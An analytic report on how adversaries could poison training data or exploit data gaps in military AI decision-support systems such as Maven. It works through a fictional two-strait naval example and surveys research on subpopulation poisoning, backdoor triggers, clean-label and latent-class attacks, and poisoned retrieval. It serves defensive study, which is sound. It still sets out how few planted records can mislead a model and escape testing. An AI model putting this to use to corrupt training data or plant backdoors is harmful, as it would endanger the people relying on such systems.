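# Data poisoning and exploitation of data gaps in military AI decision support

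## What military decision-support systems do and what data they rely on

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that turns data into assessments, warnings, target nominations or ranked options for a human who decides. Armed forces have used computers this way for decades. Older programs follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer programs use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples. Here, DSS means a system that uses AI.

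An enemy who cannot tamper with a decision-support system's software may still be able to mislead the system through the data it depends on. One way is data poisoning, which means deliberately placing false or misleading material in the data a model learns from or the documents it retrieves. Another is to exploit a data gap, which is something that matters to a decision but is missing from the system's data, or is covered only by sparse or outdated data. An adversary can do this without falsifying anything. How well either method would work depends on where the data comes from, who handles it and how much of it there is.

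### The path from data to decision

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no single clear definition of decision-support systems (DSS) in the literature and described them by six functions instead. A DSS takes many kinds of data into a knowledge base, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the knowledge base with other users, and exchanges data directly with existing military systems.

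Military decision-support systems first collect data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list inputs including sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply records and planning documents. They also list social media, other material from the internet, commercial data feeds and military chat channels. Some of these sources belong to the armed force that uses them, while others are open to posts from anyone.

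Developers then use some of the collected material to train the model. People label each example, such as "tank" or "harmless", and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model contains those numbers but usually no copy of the training records, which makes it hard to trace a wrong answer back to a bad record.

In use, the model receives live data that was not in its training set. A large language model (LLM), which reads and produces text, may also fetch documents when a user asks a question and base its answer on them, a process called retrieval. A new document can therefore change an answer within minutes of its arrival, without any retraining.

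Training can continue while a system is in use. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a general design in which operators keep retraining the model, continuously or at intervals, on data from its own operations. In such a system, a false signal that misleads the people on watch may be in the training data a few months later.

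Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. A common method weights each report by one divided by the square of its expected error. Suppose a radar measures a ship's distance as 10 km with an error of 1 km, and a second source reports 14 km with an error of 2 km. The weights are 1 and 0.25, and the fused estimate is (10 × 1 + 14 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 10.8 km, close to the more precise radar measurement. If the second source reports an error of 0.5 km instead, its weight rises to 4 and the estimate moves to 13.2 km. The calculation is correct in both cases, but it uses each source's stated error without checking it.

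The system produces a recommendation from the fused picture, and a person reviews it. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that AI changes this person's role. Staff officers used to assemble the picture themselves, but with a DSS they mostly interpret the software's picture, judge the risks and decide how to act. Pfaff also points out that some outputs are much easier to check than others. If a model labels an object a tank, an operator can check the image. If it proposes a plan or estimates the enemy's intentions, the operator has no known correct answer to compare the output with beforehand, and perhaps none afterwards, because luck also affects whether a plan succeeds.

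### Two systems in use: Maven and GenAI.mil

The best-known American DSS is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is roughly 70 pages a second, far more than any staff could read.

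The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the test did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven had become central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Once a human approves, the corps's system automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units.

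Maven has grown quickly since then. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day) during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the services to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Since 1 October every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to use it.

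These figures come from officials who favour the system, and they measure use and speed. They do not include the share of Maven's nominations that were wrong, the most important figure for judging its exposure to bad data.

Maven is also replacing other software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too. This consolidation could improve safety. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe headquarters that plan air strikes from separate copies of spreadsheets and slides. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy, civilians may die. A shared knowledge base removes that error, but it also spreads a false entry to everyone at once and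 leaves fewer separate systems with conflicting data that might expose it.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, gives military and civilian staff access to general-purpose commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. By September 2026, it also offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Pentagon's latest usage figure is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and 3 million people are eligible to use the platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Much of this use is presumably office work. The platform acts as a DSS when an officer uses it to summarise reports or compare options before a decision.

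In its launch release, the Department of War cleared the platform's tools for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The release also presented Gemini's retrieval and its connection to Google Search as safeguards against invented answers. Both probably reduce invention, but they also make answers depend on what the search returns, and anybody can publish on the open web. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes the Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which instead draws on a curated set of approved documents. A curated set is harder to contaminate, but a chatbot that relies on one can answer only the questions its curators foresaw.

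Maven and GenAI.mil are not completely separate in practice. A Pentagon task force now works alongside units and builds tools for them on both platforms, and on a third called the War Data Platform.

### Why the data run out where they matter most

Military data amounts to 6 million pages a day. The Defense Logistics Agency alone handles some 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). But nearly all of this material describes routine activity, so data is scarce on the rare events with which commanders most need help.

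Wars between great powers are the rarest of these events. No two great powers have fought each other at full scale since 1945, so a model meant to recognise the opening moves of such a war has almost nothing recent to learn from. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an earlier CSET study (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar point about popular uprisings. Social media supply a vast number of posts, but the uprisings a model would have to predict number in the hundreds at most.

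Secrecy further reduces the available data. Adversaries hide their most valuable capabilities, which are often few in number, and some adversaries hide them better than others. A new type of submarine or missile has hardly any track record, and its owner has a strong incentive to keep it that way. Secrecy also limits how a force can use its own records. Mazol noted that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and secure computing power is expensive and scarce.

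Other records exist but are outdated or inaccessible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to new military DSS was access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and private spreadsheets. American artillery units' reports of their remaining ammunition are known for being incomplete and inaccurate, so the software has an imperfect picture even of friendly forces. Probasco and colleagues add that a unit with poor communications may be missing from the data, while a single busy sensor can supply so much of it that people and machines rely on that sensor too heavily.

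Simulation can fill some gaps in the data. Engineers understand the physics of missiles, ships and aircraft and can test a simulated flight against a real one. Nobody has a comparable model of how a government or a crew will behave under threat, and simulated examples of human decisions reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation. Data from elsewhere may also be a poor substitute. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might do badly on images from Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Such images would be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike those the model was trained on. Probasco and colleagues conclude that where observations are too few, a DSS is less useful than traditional intelligence analysis, because human analysts can reason from a wider understanding of the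 case.

A modern language model has some of that wider understanding, which is one reason forces turn to commercial products, but its makers trained it largely on text from outside the armed forces. Forces also use purchased satellite images, shipping data and social media to cover places where they have no sensors of their own. Another reason to use commercial data and models is that they are cheap and quick to obtain. A force that fills its gaps this way takes in data that it did not collect and whose provenance (the record of where the data came from and who has changed it) it may be unable to establish.

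### A fictional example: two straits

An imaginary navy uses a maritime warning system to monitor two straits, one a busy commercial route and the other remote. The system indicates to a duty officer whether a group of ships looks harmless or hostile. It was trained on 1,010 past episodes, each containing a record of ships' movements, radar returns, radio identity signals and related reports, plus the label analysts later gave it. The busy strait supplied 1,000 of the episodes and the remote one supplied 10.

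The remote strait is a sparse region, a part of the range of possible inputs with few examples in the training data. Errors there barely change an overall score. If the system judges 95 per cent of the busy strait's 1,000 episodes correctly and all 10 of the remote strait's wrongly, it still gets 950 out of 1,010 right, or 94 per cent. The busy strait dominates this average because it has far more episodes, although the navy may care about the two straits equally.

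### What an attacker can try

The standard catalogue of attacks on such systems is the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2025. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, NIST sorts attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective. An attack on availability makes the system useless, for instance by causing so many false alarms in the busy strait that officers stop reading them. An attack on integrity produces wrong answers, such as "harmless" for a particular warship. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its data. An adversary could learn, for example, that the data contain only ten episodes from the remote strait, and so know where to go. Generative systems are also open to misuse, in which someone gets the model to produce output its makers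 meant to prevent. Supply-chain attacks, which come through outside suppliers of data, models or software, are a further class in NIST's taxonomy.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In security research, a white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Most realistic cases fall somewhere in between. An enemy attacking a classified DSS may have even less than black-box knowledge, because it might never see a warning, only whether a patrol aircraft takes off.

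An attacker's access matters at least as much as their knowledge, because different people can reach the data at each stage. The table matches points of access to NIST's names for the attacks.

| What the attacker can reach | Stage | What this allows | NIST's nearest terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records or their labels | Labelling and training | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning |
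| Only the scene that sensors observe | Live feeds, and later training | Deceptive input; poisoning if the navy keeps the records | Evasion, clean-label poisoning |
| Documents that a language model fetches | Retrieval | Poisoning of retrieved text | Indirect prompt injection |
| The model itself, or its supplier | Training and updates | Direct changes to the model | Model poisoning |
| Questions and answers only | Recommendation | Searching for weak spots | Black-box evasion, model extraction |

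Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize the overlap in NIST's categories, which include three separate entries for model poisoning alone. Terms for planted documents also vary. Indirect prompt injection strictly means hiding instructions in a document so that a language model follows them, whereas a planted document may simply state something false. In this report, data poisoning includes false material in retrieved documents as well as in training data.

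Four kinds of failure can look identical to the duty officer, who in each case sees the word "harmless" beside a hostile ship.

In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the data used to train a model. For example, before a navy trains its decision-support system, an adversary could send disguised military vessels that behave like a fishing fleet through a remote strait several times. Analysts would label these passages harmless in good faith, and the model would learn to treat the pattern as safe.

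A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. For example, someone with access to the training records could add an odd sequence of radio signals to a few of them and label those records harmless. The system would perform normally in tests, because no tester would send the sequence. Months later, a warship could send it and the system would label the ship harmless.

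A deceptive input can make a sound model produce a wrong answer by giving it false data. If a warship broadcasts the identity of a merchant vessel, for example, a system that labels it a merchant vessel has processed its data correctly. In one form of deception, which the technical literature calls evasion, the attacker designs an input specifically to cross the boundary between one model output and another.

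A system can make errors without any action by an adversary. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic example of an image classifier that learned to find tanks in winter or European scenes and then has to find them in a desert. In the remote strait, all ten episodes could date from summer, which would leave the system with no basis for judging how ships move there in winter.

An adversary can also exploit that kind of error. If it learns or guesses that the system has no winter episodes, it can send its ships in January under their true identities. A search for tampering would find nothing, because no records or signals would be falsified.

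## Why a few false records matter more where data are sparse

An adversary can exploit the shortage of data on the remote strait by sailing through it in winter. The same shortage means the adversary needs fewer false records to mislead a model about the strait, because each one is weighed mainly against the ten genuine records.

### Ten false records in two straits

Suppose the navy's system estimates, for each strait separately, how often an attack follows when a group of ships gathers. Its records show 100 attacks in 1,000 episodes for the busy strait and 1 attack in 10 episodes for the remote one. Both proportions are 10 per cent, but a proportion based on ten episodes is unreliable. Statisticians therefore often combine the records with a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each rate is before any data arrive. The Beta(1,1) prior treats every rate between 0 and 100 per cent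 as equally likely. Using it has the same effect as adding one imaginary attack and one imaginary quiet episode to the records. After s attacks in n episodes, the estimated rate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 101/1,002 for the busy strait and 2/12 for the remote one. The estimate for the remote strait is higher because two imaginary episodes count for more among ten real ones than among a thousand. An adversary then plants ten false records, all labelled "attack followed", in the data for one of the straits.

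| Strait | Genuine records | Estimate before | Estimate after ten false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100 attacks in 1,000 episodes | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Remote | 1 attack in 10 episodes | 16.7% | 54.5% |

In both cases the false records make up about 1 per cent of all the navy's records (10 of 1,020). They barely change the estimate for the busy strait, but in the remote strait they make an unlikely attack look likely. The adversary would need about 980 false records to raise the busy strait's estimate to 54.5 per cent. In general, m false attack records raise an estimate of p by m(1 − p) / (n + 2 + m), where n counts only that strait's genuine episodes, so the size of the rest of the database has no effect.

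A careful system would also report how uncertain its estimate is, but this gives little protection. Before the attack, the 95 per cent range for the remote strait runs from about 2 to 41 per cent, wide enough to make an officer cautious. Afterwards it runs from about 34 to 74 per cent, which is about as wide but no longer includes the 10 per cent rate in the genuine records. The calculation accounts for the small number of records, but it assumes they are true.

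An adversary planning an attack would probably prefer the estimate to fall, but lowering this kind of estimate takes more false records than raising it, because attacks are rare to begin with. Ten false "no attack" records lower the remote strait's estimate from 16.7 to 9.1 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 188.

The figures also depend on the system treating the two straits separately. If it pooled all its records into one estimate, ten false attack records would raise that estimate only from 10.1 to 11.0 per cent, but the system would then have no separate estimate for the remote strait. A compromise is to use the busy strait's record as a prior for the remote one. If that prior counts as 100 episodes with a 10 per cent attack rate, the ten false records raise the remote estimate from 10 to 17.5 per cent. Ten genuine attacks would raise it by the same amount, so a system that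 resists false records in this way is equally slow to respond to a real change.

### One point far from the rest

Many models fit a line or curve through their data instead of counting cases. Statisticians measure how strongly a single record pulls a fitted line towards itself by its leverage. For a line with one input, x, a record's leverage is

1/n + (x − mean)² / Sxx

where n is the number of records, the mean is the average of their x values and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. All three include the record itself. If a record has a leverage of 0.5, raising its reported outcome by 10 units raises the fitted line at that point by 5 units.

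Suppose a navy fits a line that predicts a threat score from x, a measure of how unusual a group of ships' movements are. The navy has 100 genuine records with a mean x of 0 and an Sxx of 100, so a typical record lies about 1 unit from the average. A false record added at x = 0 has a leverage of 1/101, or about 0.01. A false record added at x = 10 instead shifts the mean to about 0.1 and raises Sxx to about 199, which gives it a leverage of 1/101 + 98/199, or about 0.50. Raising the threat score on that one record by 10 points would therefore raise the line at x = 10 by about 5 points, despite the 100 genuine records.

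The false record pulls the line strongly because it is isolated. If ten genuine records already lay at x = 10, one more record there would have a leverage of only 0.08. The damage is mostly local. Raising the isolated record's threat score by 10 units lifts the line by 5 units at x = 10 but by only 0.05 at x = 0, where most of the data lie. The false record also looks less wrong than it is, because the line moves toward it and a threat score that is 10 units too high sits only 5 units above the fitted line.

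An analyst who plotted these data would notice a point ten units out. A less extreme record, at x = 3, still has a leverage of 0.09, nine times that of a record in the middle. Real systems also use many inputs, and a record can have an ordinary value for each input but a very unusual combination of values.

### Attacks on one group of cases

Researchers have tested the same idea on neural networks, which are far more flexible than a straight line. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "subpopulation attack" for poisoning that spoils a model's answers for one group of natural cases and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The paper studies a fairly restricted attacker, who can add records to the training set but cannot change or remove existing ones, see the actual training data or the finished model's internal numbers, or alter inputs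 once the model is in use. The attacker does have a separate set of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model, and in most of the experiments also knows the model's general design.

The attacker first chooses a group, either by a known attribute such as age or by using a clustering program to sort similar cases together. The attacker then takes examples of that group from the separate data, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measured target damage, the rise in the error rate on new cases from the chosen group, and collateral damage, the rise on cases outside it. Because they used new cases, high target damage means the model learned a wrong rule for the whole group and did not just memorise the planted examples.

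Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs. They report that adding 126 poisoned images to 25,000 genuine ones produced a 74 per cent error on one group. Their detailed results list an average of 144 images for the worst-hit group, but both numbers are close to half of one per cent of the training set. In UTKFace, a collection of portraits that the model had to classify by gender, adding 29 poisoned images to 7,000 raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points. For the five worst-hit groups, the attacks raised the error outside the targeted group by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on UTKFace.

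These attacks were small compared with the whole training set but not compared with the group. In both experiments, the damage was close to its maximum once the group contained as many false records as genuine ones, the same ratio as the ten false and ten genuine records in the remote strait.

The headline figures are also the worst cases among 100 groups. On CIFAR-10, target damage averaged about 52 points across the ten worst-hit groups, but fell to about 16 points when the attacker chose the groups using a different type of network from the victim's. A model that classified film reviews was harder to attack, with at most 20 points of damage when false and genuine records were equal in number. Groups found by clustering were usually more vulnerable than groups chosen for their meaning. An attacker with no particular target therefore has an advantage over one that wants to pass through a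 particular strait and has to attack whatever group that strait's traffic forms.

### Why overall accuracy hides local damage

The busy strait dominates the navy's overall score, and the same weighting hides the effect of poisoning a small group:

overall fall = share of group × target damage + share of the rest × collateral damage

If a group makes up 1 per cent of cases and its error rate rises by 74 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.74 points. Engineers could easily mistake a drop that small for ordinary variation between two training runs.

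Chest X-rays provide a realistic example, although the attacker here is more powerful and can rewrite existing labels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained pneumonia-detection models using a collection of 26,684 images. In each experiment they picked one group of patients by sex, age or both and changed some or all of its "pneumonia" labels to "no finding". The models then missed more pneumonia in that group, with little effect on their overall performance. Among the age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable.

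Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on two outside collections of X-rays. The damage showed up there for most groups, but not for patients under 20, because the outside collections contained no children. A poisoned model will pass testing if the test set has no data on the group the attacker targeted. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were too few of them to measure the effect reliably.

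The navy would have the same difficulty detecting tampering, because data too sparse to train a model well are usually also too sparse to show that someone has tampered with it. Suppose the navy sets aside ten remote-strait episodes as a test, and poisoning has cut the system's accuracy there to 60 per cent. The system would still get eight or more of the ten right about one time in six. A sound system with 90 per cent accuracy would get seven or fewer right about one time in fourteen.

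### A proof about models that treat each group separately

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no purely automatic defence can protect one class of models from subpopulation attacks. In their proof, the training data fall into k separate groups, and the learning program knows which group each record belongs to. For each group, the model gives whichever of two answers fits more training labels. The proof relies on the model being locally dependent, meaning that its answer for a group depends only on that group's labels.

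If k groups share N records, the smallest group has at most N/k of them. The attacker copies every record in that group and reverses the label on each copy. The group then contains equal evidence for both answers, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, and at most one more false record decides the vote. In the remote strait, which has nine quiet episodes and one attack, nine false attack records are enough to give attacks a ten-to-nine majority.

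When some groups are much rarer than others, an attacker needs far fewer than N/k false records. The paper's example has 1,000 records in five groups, and the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of cases. N/k is 200, but 20 false records are enough with a probability above 99 per cent. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem from the smallest group to any group, for an attacker who can reverse existing labels. In this setting, the number of labels the attacker must reverse is proportional to the size of the group, so attacks on smaller groups require fewer reversed labels.

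The proof applies to real systems only to the extent that they satisfy its assumption of local dependence. Earlier theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman found this property in several simple methods, including one that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours, and suggested that neural networks share it. In the experiments, however, no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many false records as genuine ones, so the networks were not fully local. The theorem also covers only defences that work from the training data alone. Jagielski and colleagues note that people could detect an attack with a separate, carefully labelled set of test cases if they knew which groups to include. Existing automatic defences gave patchy protection in their tests.

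Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a rule that does not require local dependence. If even the best learning method needs n clean records to answer a particular case correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. The rule leaves out constant factors and assumes an attacker who knows what clean data look like and can remove records as well as add them. Wang and colleagues proved it for several idealised problems, but it remains a conjecture for the rest.

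The conjecture helps show when sparse data are dangerous. The remote strait supplies one episode in 101, so a random sample needs about 101 episodes to include one from there. If only remote episodes provide evidence about the remote strait, n is at least about 101, and the system can tolerate roughly 1,010/101 = 10 false records, which equals the number of genuine records from the remote strait. But if ships behave alike in both straits, the busy strait's records also count as evidence, so n is much smaller and the system can tolerate many more false records.

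### When small groups are hard to poison

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between sparsity and vulnerability in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They attacked more than 12,000 groups in artificial data and about 2,700 in Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of false records that made the model misclassify half the group. Group size alone did not correlate strongly with that number.

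Class separability, or how cleanly the two classes divide, did matter. When the classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack, because many cases already lay close to the model's dividing line. In one such dataset, the most difficult attack that Rose and colleagues illustrate needed false records equal to 3.5 per cent of the training set. When the classes were well separated, the illustrated attacks needed about 5 to 36 per cent. An adversary that makes its warships move like fishing boats reduces separability even before it plants any false labels.

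Within well-separated data, the best predictor was what Rose and colleagues call the model loss difference. Loss measures how badly a model fits a set of records. The attacker wants to produce a target model, which gives the wrong answer for the chosen group. The loss difference is the target model's loss on the genuine data minus the clean model's. If it is small, a model can be wrong about the group and still fit everything else almost as well as the clean model does, so the genuine data do little to counteract the false records.

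*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) gives the mathematical reason. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the false records have to make up for the target model's worse fit to the genuine ones. Each false record can favour the target model over the clean one by only a limited amount. Leaving aside a small adjustment that many training methods add, the attacker therefore needs at least

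loss difference / largest gain from one false record

The two straits show how this relates to group size. For simplicity, let the loss be the number of wrong answers, so each false record shifts the loss by at most one in the attacker's favor. The clean model answers "no attack" everywhere, and the attacker wants it to answer "attack".

| What the model can change | Extra errors on genuine records | False records needed |
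|---|---|---|
| Its answer for the remote strait alone | 8 | 9 |
| Its answer for the busy strait alone | 800 | 801 |
| Only one shared answer for both straits | 808 | 809 |

If the model can answer for each strait separately, changing its answer for a strait with few records changes the loss only slightly, and the attack on the remote strait takes about one-ninetieth as many false records as the attack on the busy one. If the model has a single answer for both, the attacker gains no advantage from the remote strait having fewer records. Most real models fall somewhere between these cases. A sparse region is easy to poison when few genuine records, anywhere in the data, would become harder to fit if the model's answer for that region changed.

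The experiments by Rose and colleagues are near the shared end of this range. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with one straight boundary. Such a model cannot move the boundary for one small group without also moving it for the group's neighbours. One comparison involved two groups of similar size, at similar distances from the boundary, which the model classified perfectly before the attack. Attacking one group took only half as many false records as attacking the other because of where the remaining data lay. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear how well their findings extend to more complex models.

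Their results also show that it is hard to guess which groups are vulnerable from their descriptions. Among women in clerical jobs in the Adult data, an attack on the group recorded as "not in family" needed false records equal to 7 per cent of the training set, while an attack on the "unmarried" group needed only 2 per cent. The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. A navy therefore could not safely assume that two equally remote straits were equally vulnerable to false records.

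A model's confidence is another possible guide to vulnerability, but the evidence is mixed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examines attacks on single chosen cases and argues that average success rates mislead because they mix easy targets with hard ones. Where a clean model was highly confident, the average success rate fell as low as 47 per cent for some target classes. Rose and colleagues found no strong link between a whole group's vulnerability and how well the clean model fitted that group. Confidence may therefore be more useful for judging the risk to one known ship than to a whole region.

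### Larger models and very small groups

A more flexible model can change its answer for one group without changing its answers for others, so larger models should be easier to poison in this way. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets: the Adult data, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. They reversed labels within groups defined by attributes such as religion, hair colour or education. In their strongest comparison across all three datasets, poisoning did 89 per cent more damage to the largest models than to the smallest on Adult, 45 per cent more on the comments and 22 per cent more on the photographs. With a weaker attack, model size made no difference on the photographs.

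Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. One such group held 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhism, out of about 269,000 comments. Poisoning it lowered the smallest language model's accuracy on that group by 2 points and a larger model's by 82 points. For the largest groups, model size hardly mattered, because poisoning lowered every model's accuracy.

Surprisingly, the smallest groups lost only about 4 points of accuracy on average in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even under strong attack. This seems to contradict the calculation for the remote strait. Part of the explanation is that Gupta and colleagues scaled the number of false labels to the size of the group, so the smallest groups received the fewest. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when the attacker can use the same number of false records against any group, as in the comparison of the two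 straits. Some of the photograph groups may also have had as few as ten test images, too few to measure accuracy precisely.

The budget is only part of the explanation, however. In the strongest attack on the comments, two thirds of a group's labels were false, enough to reverse the answer of any model that followed the majority within the group. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn a rule for the smallest groups as a whole. Presumably the models classified these cases by their resemblance to larger groups. That protects against poisoning, but if ten false records from the remote strait have no effect on a system, ten true ones may have no effect either, and the system will assess the strait using traffic patterns from elsewhere.

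A model may be more likely to form a separate rule for a small group when the data mark the group out plainly. Groups that made up about 3 per cent of the training set lost up to 80 percentage points of accuracy in the Adult data, about 35 in the comments and about 25 in the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because Adult lists attributes such as education directly, whereas a model has to infer age or hair colour from a photograph. Military records usually include coordinates and times. A warning system that takes these as inputs is probably more like the Adult case than the photographs, which would make it easier to poison one place or season separately. None of these studies used military data, and the largest image model Gupta and colleagues tested had 45 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial language models.

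### Rare classes and missing ones

Data can also be sparse because the thing to be recognised is rare. In a warning system, the "hostile" class is nearly always much smaller than the "harmless" class, and this imbalance helps an attacker who wants to hide something.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied this with backdoors in models trained on images of handwritten digits. They added a trigger to a few images of rare digits and labelled them as the most common digit. They kept the number of poisoned images the same while raising the ratio between the largest and smallest classes in steps up to 200 to 1, and the backdoor worked more often at each step. Removing images from the rare classes also shrinks the training set, so the same number of poisoned images becomes a larger share of it, but the pattern was the same when they held that share constant. They argue that a model trained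 on unbalanced data already favours the common class, and the poison strengthens that tendency. Several existing detection methods also became much less reliable as the imbalance grew.

This changes the earlier conclusion that an attacker needs more false records to create false calm than to create false alarms. That conclusion concerned an estimated rate, and lowering a rate from 17 per cent to 1 per cent takes many records. A system that only chooses between "harmless" and "hostile" will already choose "harmless" for most unclear cases, so the attacker only needs to weaken the few genuine records that would make it choose "hostile".

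The extreme case of sparse data is having no genuine records at all. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe an attack in which every poisoned example belongs to a class that the system was not designed to recognise. The attacker labels these examples as one of the known classes, and the model learns to treat the new class as a variety of the known one. Yang and colleagues mention that such an attack could make a system classify a foe as a friend. For example, an adversary might get ten passages by a new type of missile boat, which a navy's analysts have never recorded, into the navy's training data as fishing trips. In the Beta(1,1) calculation, the estimated probability of an attack is 50 per cent when there are no records, and ten false "no attack" records lower it to 8.3 per cent. A check for conflicting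 labels would find none, because all the records of that boat have the same label.

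## Poisoning the training data of image and sensor models

The ten false records in the remote strait were all mislabeled. An attacker who targets a model that processes images, radar returns or radio signals can also leave the labels correct and alter the examples, or plant a backdoor. These attacks require different kinds of access to the training data, and some are much easier for a tester to notice than others.

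### False labels, altered examples and backdoors

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some training images but not the images themselves. A subpopulation attack puts all the false labels on one group. If they are scattered at random instead, the model learns from contradictory examples and gets somewhat worse at everything. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random flips on small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images in each set. When 20 per cent of the digits had random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, fell from 90 to 83 per cent, a drop that a tester who knew the earlier score would notice. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

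In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the examples but leaves the labels correct, so a person who checks a poisoned picture of a truck sees a truck labelled "truck". *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that such attacks rely on faint patterns that affect a model but that people do not notice. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, Strom (2021) describes a version from 2018 called feature collision. The attacker picks a target, such as a photograph of one tank, and slightly alters pictures of trucks until the model's internal representation of them resembles that of the tank. Training then teaches the model to answer "truck" for anything with that representation, including the tank. A tester still sees normal accuracy. According to *NT-ML* (2025), clean-label attacks generally succeed less often than attacks with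 false labels.

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels to the desired answer. The model learns the normal task but also learns to associate the trigger with that answer. Khan and Abusaqer put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of some training pictures and labelled them all as one class. In every test, the models gave the attacker's answer for at least 96.7 per cent of new pictures with the square. Accuracy on pictures without the square changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. The random forest, which label flipping had barely affected, gave the attacker's answer for every digit with the square. Random false labels conflict with each other and with the genuine data, whereas the backdoor examples all link the square to the same class, and no genuine picture contains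 the square.

Backdoors do not always need false labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) points out that inspectors can easily find mislabelled pictures that share a visible trigger, such as sunglasses. It proposes an attack in which the training pictures are correctly labelled and faintly altered but do not show the trigger. The attacker later sets off the backdoor with a real object.

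The share of data an attacker must alter varies widely between experiments. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded nearly 98 per cent of the time after altering one example in a thousand. The attack in the military test described below needed to alter several hundred in a thousand and had much poorer results.

### How poisoned data get into a training set

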